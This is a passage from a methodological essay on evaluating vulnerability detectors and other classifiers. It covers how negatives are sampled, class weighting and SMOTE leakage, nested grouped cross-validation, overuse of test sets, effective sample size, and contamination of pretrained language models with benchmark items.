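This doesn't show that the random forest used the shortcut, but its input was the words in each test, and words often identify a project. For example, `unsafeatomic` occurs in 26% of the stable tests and in none of the flaky ones, which may reflect the habits of one or two projects. Drawing equal numbers of flaky and stable tests from each project would show how much of the score remains when the project no longer predicts the label.

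#### Projects with only one label

When a project has only positives or only negatives, m is 0 and the project drops out. In the Swift data, this would happen to swift-snapshot-testing, which has two flaky tests and no stable ones because the collection of stable tests did not cover it. Losing two tests out of 91 matters little, but the same rule would drop 11 of the 18 collections of prompts that Fomin merged, because each of those 11 has only one label.

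Dropping one-label groups also narrows the claim that the test results can support. The balanced test set leaves out projects with no reported vulnerabilities, although many future users of a detector will have projects like that. These projects are therefore worth scoring separately by their false positive rate, which needs only negatives. In the training set, the model learns the shortcut from one-label projects, but they also add variety, so the decision to drop them there should depend on validation results.

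If a company will run the detector only on projects A and B, the project an example comes from is a legitimate clue to its label, and a test set with labels balanced within each project would understate the detector's performance.

### Which negatives to include

Converting precision to another prevalence works only if the false positive rate in the test equals the rate in use, and that depends on the kinds of negative in the test set. If $v_k$ is the share of kind k among the negatives and $F_k$ is the share of that kind the detector flags, then

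$$F = \sum_k v_k F_k$$

Suppose a detector flags 50% of functions that developers have just repaired, 20% of other functions in the same files, and 5% of the rest of the code. If a test set's negatives are 20% repaired functions, 40% functions from the same files and 40% functions from elsewhere, the false positive rate F is 20%. In a scan of a whole code base, perhaps 0.1% of the negatives are recent repairs and 1% are from the same files, so F is 5.2%. With a recall of 60% and a prevalence of 1%, the precision calculated from the test set's F is 2.9%, but the scan's precision would be 10.4%. Reporting the false positive rate $F_k$ for each kind of negative lets readers calculate F for their own mix.

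For each vulnerable method in JavaVulBench, Szolnoki and Antal aimed to include six other methods as negatives, three from the same file, two from the same project and one from a random project. They also included the patched version of the method as a negative where they had one. The dataset has 5,281 vulnerable methods, 4,964 patched ones and 20,392 other negatives. That is about four other negatives per vulnerable method instead of six, perhaps because small files have too few methods to draw from.

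Non-vulnerable methods from the same file as a vulnerable one share its author, its subject and often its library calls, so a model can't use those to tell them apart. Methods from a random project are easier to distinguish for reasons unrelated to security. The 17% share of vulnerable methods results from this sampling and the number of methods available. It doesn't estimate how common vulnerabilities are in Java, so F1 and PR-AUC on this dataset don't predict performance on a real code base.

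#### Pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions

The strictest negative example for a vulnerable function is its repaired version. Ding and colleagues formed 5,480 such pairs in PrimeVul, keeping only those whose versions share at least 80% of their text. Both versions have the same project, author and purpose, so pairing them works like balanced sampling within a group of two.

PrimeVul's paired test counts a pair as correct only if the model labels both the vulnerable and the safe version correctly. StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul, labelled 2.3% of the 564 test pairs correctly, called both versions safe in 88.3% and swapped the labels in 1.2%. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, labelled 12.9% correctly, called both versions vulnerable in 54.3% and both safe in 24.5%, and swapped the labels in 8.3%.

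Guessing at random gets about 25% of pairs right, and Ding and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did no better than guessing. This comparison underrates a model that gives both versions the same label in most pairs. A model that can't tell the versions apart should reverse the labels in about as many pairs as it gets right. GPT-4 got about 73 pairs right and reversed about 47, a difference that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. It therefore had a weak ability to tell the versions apart. Current models are far stronger than the GPT-4 of 2024.

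Pairing each flawed function with its fixed version is a good way to test whether a model recognises the flaw itself, but a poor way to estimate how many false alarms it will raise. Most functions that a detector scans never had a flaw, and they may be much easier to classify correctly than recently fixed ones.

#### Testing on whole code bases

Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, built Real-Vul to imitate a scan of entire projects. (This is not the Chakraborty group that proposed ReVeal.) They took the ten projects with the most vulnerabilities in BigVul. The 80% of vulnerable functions fixed earliest went into the training set and the rest into the test set. For the negatives, they extracted all the other functions from a snapshot of each project, which they call "uncertain" because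 some may have undiscovered flaws. The test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 uncertain ones, a prevalence of 0.12%.

They also removed any uncertain function identical to a known vulnerable one. The usual way of collecting data can give the same function both labels. A function that one security fix leaves unchanged is labeled negative, and if a later fix changes it, the same code is also labeled positive. In the ReVeal dataset, 15% of the vulnerable functions also appeared as negatives.

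LineVul had the largest drop in precision, from 96% on a random split of BigVul to 1% on Real-Vul, while its recall rose from 84% to 90%. The precision of ReVeal fell from 29% to 10%, and that of IVDetect, another detector, from 39% to 2%.

Part of LineVul's drop comes from prevalence and part from differences between the two datasets' negatives. Its accuracy, precision and recall on BigVul imply a false positive rate of roughly 0.9%. At Real-Vul's prevalence, that rate would give a precision of about 10%. But LineVul flagged about 11% of the uncertain functions in Real-Vul, which cut precision by another factor of ten. BigVul's negatives come from commits that fixed vulnerabilities, so they include little of the ordinary code that makes up most of a project. The random split probably also made BigVul's negatives easier to classify, because LineVul had trained on similar functions.

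The recall of 90% is probably too high. Real-Vul took its vulnerable functions from BigVul, and LineVul had trained on a random 80% of BigVul, so many of those functions were probably in its training data. The paper also reports an AUC of 0.58 for LineVul on Real-Vul, which contradicts the reported recall of 90% and false positive rate of 11%, since together they imply an AUC of at least 0.80. The sharp drop in precision is consistent with the formula, but the other figures may be unreliable.

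### Balancing the training set

There are several ways to make a model pay more attention to a rare class during training. Researchers can discard negatives (undersampling), add positives (oversampling) or keep the data and use class weights, which make errors on the rare class cost more. With a weight of w on positives, the usual loss for a record is

$$-\left[\,w\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

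where y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, and p is the model's predicted probability that the record is positive. If the true probability is q, the average loss is lowest at

$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

The weight multiplies the odds, q/(1 − q), by w. With a weight of 30, a function with a 3.2% chance of being vulnerable gets a predicted probability of 0.5 and is flagged at the usual threshold. Copying every positive 30 times or keeping one negative in 30 changes the average loss in the same way. If a model learns the probabilities perfectly, none of these methods changes how it ranks the functions, so they have the same effect as lowering the threshold. Real models are imperfect, so balancing may also change what they learn, but it is only worthwhile if it improves results more than moving the threshold would.

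Ding and colleagues tested class weights of 5, 20, 30 and 40 on UniXcoder because PrimeVul has about 32 safe functions for each vulnerable one. F1 rose slightly, from 0.214 without weights to 0.245 with one of the weights. But when allowed to flag at most 0.5% of the safe functions, the model still missed about 90% of the vulnerable ones at every weight. The share of pairs in which it called both versions vulnerable rose from 12% to between 18% and 26%. The weighted models flagged more functions but were no better at telling vulnerable ones from safe ones, as expected from the algebra.

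This suggests that imbalance was not the main reason for UniXcoder's poor score on PrimeVul. It also casts doubt on other F1 gains from class weights, such as the one Chen and colleagues found on unseen projects, because flagging more functions can raise F1 by itself.

Balancing made a bigger difference on Real-Vul, where the training set has about 174 uncertain functions for each vulnerable one. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues trained each detector once on all the training data and once on equal numbers of both labels, and tested both versions on the same natural test set. Trained on all the data, LineVul had a precision and recall of 0%. Trained on balanced data, it had a recall of 99%, a precision of 11% and an F1 of 0.20. The other three detectors also improved. The researchers didn't report how the models trained on all the data would have done with a lower threshold, so the benefit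 of balancing itself remains unclear. But because they didn't balance the test set, the precision measured on it shows how the tool would behave in a scan.

Balanced training also makes a model's probabilities too high. Dividing the predicted odds by w corrects this. In the Swift data, balancing kept one of every 246 stable tests, so w is 246. A predicted probability of 0.5 then corresponds to a real chance of about 0.4%, and a prediction of 0.99 to about 29%.

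### Why oversampling has to wait until after the split

Adding positives is safe only if they come from training records. If someone copies every positive five times and then splits the data at random, most positives in the test set will have identical copies in training. SMOTE, a popular method of oversampling, hides the problem better because its new records are not exact copies. It picks a positive record x and another positive x′ close to it, and creates a point on the line between them:

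$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,(x' - x)$$

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If SMOTE runs before the split, x or x′ may end up in the test set while the new point ends up in the training set. The model then trains on a positive example very close to a test record. With 20% of the records in the test set, the chance that it contains at least one of x and x′ is 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, used a dataset of 7,043 telephone customers, 1,869 of whom had cancelled their contracts. When Roy ran SMOTE before the split, about 36% of the synthetic training points were created from test records, and F1 rose by 13.1 points across ten kinds of classifier. Class weights, which create no records, gave no such rise with the same faulty order of steps.

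Roy attributes the whole 13.1 points to SMOTE's synthetic examples, but some of it may come from a higher share of positives in the test set. Running SMOTE on the full dataset also puts synthetic positives into the test set, which would raise the share of cancelled contracts there from 27% to about 50%. That change alone would raise the F1 of a classifier with 75% recall and a 25% false positive rate from 0.61 to 0.75. Class weights don't change the test set, so the comparison with them does not separate the two effects.

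AUC does separate them, because it does not depend on prevalence. In *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, Demircioğlu (2024) measured AUC on 15 datasets of numerical features from medical scans. He ran five-fold cross-validation 30 times on each, resampling either within the training folds or on all the data beforehand. Oversampling beforehand inflated AUC by up to 0.34. When the classes were more unequal, the method created more synthetic records and the inflation was larger, growing by about 0.10 for each one-unit increase in the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, such as from 2:1 to 3:1.

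He then repeated the comparison on random numbers with random labels, where no model can beat an AUC of 0.5. The models scored about 0.5 when SMOTE was applied inside the training folds, but up to 0.90 when it was applied before the data were split. The leak must account for the whole excess.

Dataset size may also matter. In *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation*, oversampling before splitting the data raised AUC by as much as 0.14 with plain copies and 0.23 with SMOTE on a small lung dataset, but by very little on very large datasets. In Demircioğlu's simulation on random data, the inflation was about the same at every sample size. The two results are compatible if large real datasets already contain many similar records with the same label, so one more near a test record adds little. In random data, only the synthetic neighbours help predict a test record's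 label, however many records there are.

Undersampling before the split is much less harmful, because it only deletes records. The same comparison on the lung and other datasets found no bias from it, and Demircioğlu found a bias of at most 0.042 in AUC. Early undersampling still leaves the test set with the wrong prevalence, as in the Swift study, and AUC doesn't reflect that. A high AUC may therefore be accurate while the precision reported with it is far too high.

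It is often hard to tell from a published paper whether the researchers made the mistake of resampling the data before splitting it. The survey *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) examines 71 papers that propose new versions of SMOTE. In 34 of them, the researchers state that they resampled only the training data, and in 36 they don't say. In the remaining paper, the reported number of synthetic records implies that they resampled all the data first. Demircioğlu judged that researchers had probably made this mistake in 5 of 34 radiomics papers from 2023.

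The survey also describes more than 20 studies that reported almost perfect scores for predicting premature birth. The scores collapsed when other researchers split the data before oversampling. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020), a case study of the same prediction task, explains that such scores reflect how well a model memorises records it has effectively already seen.

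A large gap between the results of oversampling and undersampling is one sign of a problem in a published paper. Demircioğlu points to a study of thyroid cancer in which the cancer had spread to the lungs in 212 of 9,738 patients. The researchers resampled before training and reported an AUC of 0.99 with oversampling and 0.85 with undersampling. The true AUC is probably close to 0.85.

To avoid the leak, researchers have to rerun the oversampling in every round of cross-validation, using only that round's training records. If the records come in groups, such as several from each patient, they have to assign whole groups to training or test before oversampling, so that no synthetic record combines a training patient with a test patient. They also leave the held-out part of each round unchanged.

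## How are the validation set and the size of the test set chosen?

Developers use the validation set to choose class weights, thresholds, network size and when to stop training. If the validation records resemble the training records more than future cases will, these choices go wrong. The test set must be large enough to give a precise score, and developers must not use it until they have finished making their choices.

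### Separating validation from training

Suppose developers want a detector that works on new projects. They hold out whole projects as a test set but draw the validation set at random from the remaining functions, so the training and validation sets contain functions from the same projects. Version A of the detector has learned to recognise projects. Its F1 is 0.60 on the validation set and 0.40 on new projects. Version B has learned less about individual projects and scores 0.55 and 0.48. The developers choose A because it does better on the validation set, and then get 0.40 on the test set.

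That 0.40 is a fair forecast for A, so nothing looks wrong, but they have discarded a version that would have scored 0.48. The mistake makes the model worse without inflating its test score. Hassnain found such a gap when comparing two random forests. The one that memorised more had a clear lead only when crates from one repository could be on both sides of the split.

Early stopping has the same weakness. Developers often stop training a network when its loss on the validation set is lowest. If that set is chosen at random, the loss can keep falling as the network learns patterns specific to each project, even after it has stopped improving on new projects. Training then runs too long.

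After setting aside the test groups, developers should split the remaining groups into training and validation sets by the same rule. With a time split, the validation records are the latest ones before the test period. If the developers choose a threshold by F1 or precision, the validation set also needs the proportion of positive cases they expect in use.

### Nested grouped cross-validation

When a dataset has few projects, one validation set and one test set may each contain only a handful. Nested cross-validation gets more out of the data by putting one cross-validation inside another. The inner one chooses the settings and the outer one scores the result. Baygin and colleagues describe the grouped version, which works like this with 100 projects and ten candidate settings:

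1. Divide the projects into five outer folds of 20.
2. Set one outer fold aside. Divide the other 80 projects into four inner folds of 20.
3. For each of the ten settings, train on three inner folds and score on the fourth. Do this four times, so that each inner fold serves once for scoring, and average the scores.
4. Pick the setting with the best average. Break ties by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the simpler model.
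5. Train a model with that setting on all 80 projects and use it once to predict the 20 projects set aside.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other outer folds. Compute the final score from the outer predictions, which cover all 100 projects.

Steps 2 to 5 require training 41 models, so the whole procedure requires 205. In general, the number of models is $K_o(K_i\,c + 1)$ for $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $c$ candidate settings.

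Every step that learns from data has to run again inside each round, including filling in missing values, selecting features, oversampling and choosing the threshold. Baygin and colleagues illustrate why with a constructed example in which 60 cases have random labels and 10,000 noise features. Selecting the features once with all 60 labels and then cross-validating gives an accuracy of 93.3%, while repeating the selection inside each training fold gives 51.7%, about what guessing would give.

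They also warn against grouping only the outer folds. The final score would still be fair, but the inner folds would favour settings that help the model recognise projects, as the random validation set favoured version A. Ungrouped inner folds are safe only if each group has a single record.

The five outer rounds may pick five different settings, so the final score describes the whole procedure of choosing and training. To get a model to use, the developers run steps 2 to 4 once more on all 100 projects, train on all of them with the setting they find, and report the earlier outer score for that model. If the outer rounds pick very different settings, the search is probably fitting noise, and a shorter list of candidates would be better.

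Nested cross-validation trains many more models as the number of settings grows. Five settings with four possible values each make 1,024 combinations, and testing them all with ten outer and five inner folds takes 51,210 models. Testing 100 combinations drawn at random takes 5,010. Even that is too many for large networks, and Baygin and colleagues accept a single grouped split into training, validation and test sets, with a few training runs from different random starting values. Nesting is also unnecessary if the developers fixed every choice before they saw the data.

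### How repeated use wears out a test set

A model's measured score differs from its true performance by chance, depending on which records are in the set. Choosing the model with the highest score favours lucky ones, so the winner's score is too high on average. Developers therefore need a separate test set, because the validation score of the version they chose has this bias. Test scores become biased in the same way once they influence which version is chosen.

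If k models all have the same true accuracy p and make independent errors, the best of their scores on n test records will be about

$$p + c_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $c_k$ is the average maximum of k draws from a standard bell curve, 1.54 for 10 models, 2.25 for 50 and 3.24 for 1,000. Baygin and colleagues calculate a case with 50 models that are each right 86% of the time and a test set of 200 records. The best one will score 91.2% on average. The formula, which is an approximation, gives 91.5%. The table gives the expected excess in percentage points for the same true accuracy.

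| Models compared | 200 test records | 2,000 test records | 20,000 test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Enlarging the test set reduces the overstatement of performance much more than testing fewer models on it. On the smallest test set, going from 50 models to 1,000 adds 2.5 points to the overstatement, while having ten times as many records cuts it by two thirds.

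Real candidates are usually variants of one another and fail on the same records, which lowers the excess. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − 0.8), or about 0.45, so the 5.5 points become about 2.5. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a decision model for European languages, reports that the developers saw the English test scores of five versions while deciding between them. The scores ran from 0.859 to 0.866, so picking the best of the five can't have added more than 0.7 points, which is less than the 2.5-point margin of error from having only 764 test records.

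#### Learning from the scores

Developers can inflate the test score further by using earlier scores to design the next model. Suppose 50 models label 200 test records by coin flips. The best of them will score about 58%. If a developer reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50% and lets all 50 vote on each record, the vote will be right on about 65% of the test records. With 200 such models, it will be right on about 79%. On new records, the vote will be right half the time in both cases.

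Keeping each change that raises the test score and dropping the others makes later models depend on earlier scores. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) compares this with fixing all k models in advance. If the models are fixed, the worst-case error of their scores on n test examples grows only with $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. If each model can depend on earlier scores, the guarantee is exponentially worse in k.

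#### The new ImageNet test sets

By that theory, the well-known image benchmarks should have stopped giving reliable estimates long ago, because hundreds of teams tuned their models on the same test images for years. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for the smaller CIFAR-10. They used the same sources and labelling instructions as the original test sets, then scored a decade's worth of models on the new images.

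Every model's accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, chance could explain a difference of about one point.

Recht and colleagues divide a drop like this into three parts: overfitting to the old test set, a difference between the old and new images, and chance. The newest models lost the least accuracy. They should have lost the most if overfitting were the main cause, because their developers had the longest history of test scores to learn from. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed. When the researchers kept only the easiest of the new images, they got almost exactly the original ImageNet accuracies, so the new images were probably just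 slightly harder.

Small differences in how people cleaned the images lowered accuracy by more than years of tuning on the test set appear to have raised it. This is reassuring about reusing a test set, but it is worrying that accuracy depends so much on how the images were cleaned.

#### What later work has added

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of choosing hyperparameters on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on two image datasets and three language tasks. In each run they trained 30 versions of a model with different settings, then picked one by its validation score and one by its test score. The version picked by test score has the highest test score of the 30, so it can't score lower than the other, but the gap was often small compared with the variation between random splits. In many runs both methods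 picked the same version.

The ranking of the models barely changed when the researchers tuned all of them on the test set. But comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on a validation set is unfair, and they cite work by Koleiev et al. in which a model deliberately tuned on the test set reached the top ranks of drug-property leaderboards. Published comparisons are often closer to this unfair case because the new method gets more tuning than the old ones. Trying thirty settings once is also a much milder form of tuning on the test set than years of feedback from test results.

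There are several explanations for why feedback has done so little harm. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) explains it by the correlation between models. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that having many possible labels makes the test answers harder to infer from a score. A vulnerability dataset has only two labels, so it lacks that protection. Blum and Hardt suggested that developers mostly react when a model clearly beats the previous best, so they ignore most of the noise.

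Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this last protection weakens when a benchmark reports many scores, because a model can then be the best in many different ways. They prove that the test set size needed grows only with log k when the number of criteria is fixed, but with √k when there are enough criteria, a number proportional to log k. They also attacked four language model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for choosing between two models and combining the rules by vote. When the benchmark revealed only new records in the overall average, the attacker's final entry came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the benchmark revealed the task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on all tasks. The paper leaves open how often the problem arises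 in ordinary development, without a deliberate attack.

For code models, the main danger is checking results on a small test set many times. The simplest defences are to choose one main measure in advance and count how often anyone has seen the test scores. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets for a series of comparisons and using each as a validation set after its round.

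### How large the test set should be

Splitting data into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test is a convention. Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues (2026), in *PRAISE*, list 80:20 and 64:16:20 as customary splits and report that there is no consensus on the proportions. They cite Joseph's result that the best ratio for linear regression depends on the number of parameters in the model, which means that no single ratio can be right for every model.

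The number of records in a test set matters more than its percentage of the data. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 120 records, of which 20 are positive. A 15% test set has 18 records and about three positives, so missing one more positive lowers recall by about 33 percentage points. In their constructed series of 20 random splits, accuracy ranged from 77.8% to 94.4%, and the split with the highest accuracy had one positive in its test set.

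One can work backwards from the precision needed. For a margin of error of ±e on a recall of R, the test set needs about

$$R(1-R)\left(\frac{1.96}{e}\right)^2$$

independent positives. A recall of 60% with a margin of five points takes about 370, and with a margin of ten points about 92. At a prevalence of 1%, 370 positives mean a test set of 37,000 functions.

Comparing two versions on the same records takes fewer records than testing each on its own set. Suppose both are right about 86% of the time, and on 10% of the records one is right and the other wrong. With 1,000 records, the margin of error on the difference between their accuracies is about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.0 if each had its own test set of that size. If the differences between candidates are too small to detect with the validation set, the choice among them will be more or less random.

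#### Counting groups instead of records

These calculations assume independent records, and functions from one project are not independent if the claim concerns new projects. A detector that does badly on one function in an unfamiliar project will probably do badly on others there. The effective sample size is the number of independent records that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

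Here n is the number of records, m is the number of records per group, and r is the correlation between records in the same group. For accuracy, r is the correlation between whether the model is right on one record and whether it is right on another in the same group.

If a test set has 10,000 functions, 200 from each of 50 projects, and r = 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the functions count as about 480 independent ones. At an accuracy of 86%, the margin of error is 3.1 points, compared with 0.7 if all 10,000 functions were independent. A correlation of 0.1 at that accuracy means that accuracy varies between projects with a standard deviation of about 11 points.

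Collecting more functions from the same projects hardly helps. With 100,000 functions from the 50 projects, the effective number is 498, and it can never exceed 50/0.1 = 500. With only 2,000 functions from 500 projects, it is about 1,540. The formula also assumes groups of similar size, and one dominant project lowers the effective number further. If a single project supplies 40% of a test set, the effective number at r = 0.1 can't be much above 60, however many other projects there are.

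*Zuse* gives a margin of error of half a point for its larger test suite, which has 20,044 records from 11 sources, but warns that this assumes independent records and that the margin is wider in practice. If records from the same source had a correlation of only 0.01, the suite would be equivalent to about 1,040 independent records and the margin would be 2.1 points, not much smaller than that of the 764-record test.

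### Intervals that respect the groups

Gurov estimated how 15 features of a line of code affect its chance of removal. When he allowed lines from the same repository to be correlated, the confidence intervals became 2.4 to 19 times as wide, as if the sample had been cut to between a sixth and about one 360th of its size. Nine of the 15 effects lost their significance. One of them, for commits made at night, had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ before the correction and 0.22 after it. These intervals are for effects in a statistical model, but ignoring correlation also makes the intervals for test scores on grouped records too narrow.

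The standard way to get an interval for a test score is to resample whole groups. With 50 test projects, one draws 50 projects at random, allowing repeats, and computes the score on all their predictions together. The interval is the middle 95% of the scores from a few thousand such draws. To compare two models, one computes the difference between their scores in each draw. The interval is still too narrow when there are few groups, as Alve's simulations with people showed. With three or four groups, listing each group's score is more informative than any interval.

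The score depends on whether records or groups count equally. In another example by Baygin and colleagues, a model is right on 90% of a fold of 10 records and 80% of a fold of 90. The average of the two folds is 85%, but only 81% of all the predictions are right. A company with one huge code base cares about the share of all predictions that are right, while a vendor with many small customers may prefer to weight projects equally.

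Resampling the test projects keeps the trained model fixed, so it doesn't show how much the result depends on which projects were in training. To measure that, developers have to repeat the grouped split several times, train a new model each time and report the spread, as Hassnain did with five splits by repository.

The splits share most of their training data, though, so their scores aren't independent experiments. Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction to the usual test of whether one model beats another. For R repeated splits, it is

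$$t = \frac{D}{s\,\sqrt{1/R + q}}$$

where D is the average difference between the two models, s is the standard deviation of that difference across splits, and q is the number of test records divided by the number of training records. Suppose one model leads by 2.5 points on average over 50 splits, with a standard deviation of 4 points and nine times as many training as test records. The ordinary test, which leaves out q, gives t = 4.42 and a p-value of 0.00005. The corrected one gives t = 1.73 and a p-value of 0.09. More repetitions would not help much, because only the 1/R term shrinks.

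### The case against leaving one out

In the exchange published by Little and colleagues, Varoquaux advises against leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one record at a time and trains on all the others. The method is common in medical imaging, and it is attractive for small datasets because each model trains on nearly all the data. But a test set of one record gives a very poor measure of error, and Varoquaux thinks having many such test sets does not make up for this. He recommends many repeated splits, with 10% to 20% of the data in each test set.

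He also objects to pooling the predictions from all the folds to compute one statistic, because each training set depends on which records are in its test set. In an extreme example, a dataset has ten positives and ten negatives, and the model predicts the more common label in its training set. Holding out one positive leaves nine positives and ten negatives, so the model predicts negative. Holding out one negative makes it predict positive. The model is wrong every time, so its accuracy is 0% when it should be 50%.

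Baygin and colleagues are less strict. They recommend pooling the held-out predictions, and their simulation suggests that leave-one-out is usually more wasteful than harmful. They generated 100 datasets of 80 records and compared leave-one-out with ten-fold cross-validation. For a stable linear model, the average accuracy was 75.5% with leave-one-out and 75.3% with ten folds, and the estimates varied from dataset to dataset by 5.5 points with leave-one-out and 6.0 with ten folds. For a decision tree, which can change completely when one record changes, the estimates varied more with leave-one-out, by 8.8 points against 7.5. Leave-one-out also required training 80 models per dataset instead of ten.

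Holding out one project or one person at a time has a similar weakness. According to Little, the estimates often vary widely because people differ so much, and a project whose examples all have the same label has no meaningful F1. Holding out 10% to 20% of the groups, several times, avoids most of these problems. Leaving out one group at a time is still useful for seeing which projects or patients a model fails on.

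## Is a test set still unseen by a pretrained model?

The splits described so far divide up the records that the developers hold, but a large language model has already trained on much of the public web and a great deal of public code before the developers start using it. Records from public projects may therefore have been in its training data, whichever split the developers put them in. The pretraining cutoff is the latest date of the data used in this initial training. Test records from before that date may be contaminated, meaning that the model has already trained on them or on their answers.

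Pretraining on the code in a test set often does not inflate a vulnerability detector's score. If the detector scans a popular open-source library, its pretraining data probably included that library's code, and this will be as true in use as in the test. The score can be inflated when the pretraining data also reveals the labels, meaning which functions were vulnerable. The commit that fixed a flaw, its entry in a public register and blog posts explaining it can all reveal this, even if the dataset itself was not in the pretraining data.

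### Models that already know the answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the old code, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task text did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the release notes of a later version. Removing copies of the benchmark from the training data would not have removed those release notes.

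OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were affected, so the probe shows contamination but not how much it raised the scores.

Another approach is to ask a model for something it could hardly know without having seen the project. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), models were given only a bug report and had to name the file containing the bug. The best model was right 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified but at most 53% of the time on projects outside the benchmark. Some of that gap may be because well-known projects are easier to guess about.

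*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of test-set leakage. The researchers tested four base models, which have had only pretraining, on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the next test questions in order, along with the correct answers. It also reproduced a spelling mistake from the original, "examble". The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched the original, apart from capitals and spacing.

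| Model | HumanEval (code) leaked | GSM8K (maths) leaked | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first to last, but the last column is too harsh because it counts every leaked item as wrong, and the model might have solved many of them anyway. On GSM8K its score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. Only 19.9% of the items had not leaked, so it solved about 86% of those, which is 5 points below its original score rather than 74. Even 86% may be too high, since the model may have seen items that it didn't write out.

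Contaminating the training data on purpose measures the possible gain more cleanly. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. It averaged 53.3% with a slightly smaller training set that included three copies of the benchmarks, and 61.2% with 1.2 million clean examples. Including the three copies therefore gave more than half the gain that came from using 80 times as much clean data.

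### The JavaVulBench audit

Szolnoki and Antal audited JavaVulBench for this risk. For each model, they divided the test cases by whether the vulnerability was published before or after the model's pretraining cutoff. The test cases in their time split date from July 2023 onwards, but 7,194 of the 12,139, or 59%, were public before Claude Sonnet 4's cutoff.

They also scored eight prompted models on 200 functions from the time split. The audit gives no counts for the last four models.

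| Model | Cutoff | Test cases at risk | Later test cases | F1, all cases | F1, later cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 1,516 | 10,623 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 3,880 | 8,259 | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | July 2024 | 5,299 | 6,840 | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 7,194 | 4,945 | 0.444 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-v2 | June 2024 | – | – | 0.152 | 0.213 |
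| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | September 2024 | – | – | 0.207 | 0.270 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | September 2024 | – | – | 0.138 | 0.186 |
| CodeLlama-13B | July 2023 | – | – | 0.331 | 0.331 |

F1 was higher on the later cases for six of the eight models, whereas it should have been lower if memory had raised the scores a lot. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the earlier cases are harder. They also write that all four of the strongest models gained, but by their own figures DeepSeek-v3 lost 0.016.

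The probe is too small to be conclusive. If it has the same proportions as the full data, about 81 of the 200 functions are later than Claude Sonnet 4's cutoff, and about 14 of those are vulnerable. Finding one more of the 14 would raise F1 by about 0.04, as much as the whole gain. The six gains are not independent evidence, because all the models were tested on the same 200 functions, and a few unusual early cases would shift every score in the same direction. For GPT-4o, only about 25 of the 200 functions would be at risk of having been seen in training, yet leaving them out raised F1 by 0.04. CodeLlama's cutoff is the month in which the test period starts, so there was almost nothing to leave out. F1 also rises with prevalence, so a larger share of vulnerable functions among the later cases would by itself raise it.

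A model that scores at least as well on later cases as on early ones may still have memorised some of the early ones, because the early cases could be harder. Suppose a new model scores 50% both on cases from before its training cutoff and on later ones. An older model, trained before any of the cases became public, scores 30% on the early cases and 40% on the later ones. The early cases are 10 points harder for the older model, so memorisation may have raised the new model's score on them by 10 points. Comparing the two models on both groups would reveal this gap, but the new model may instead be better at whatever makes the early cases hard.

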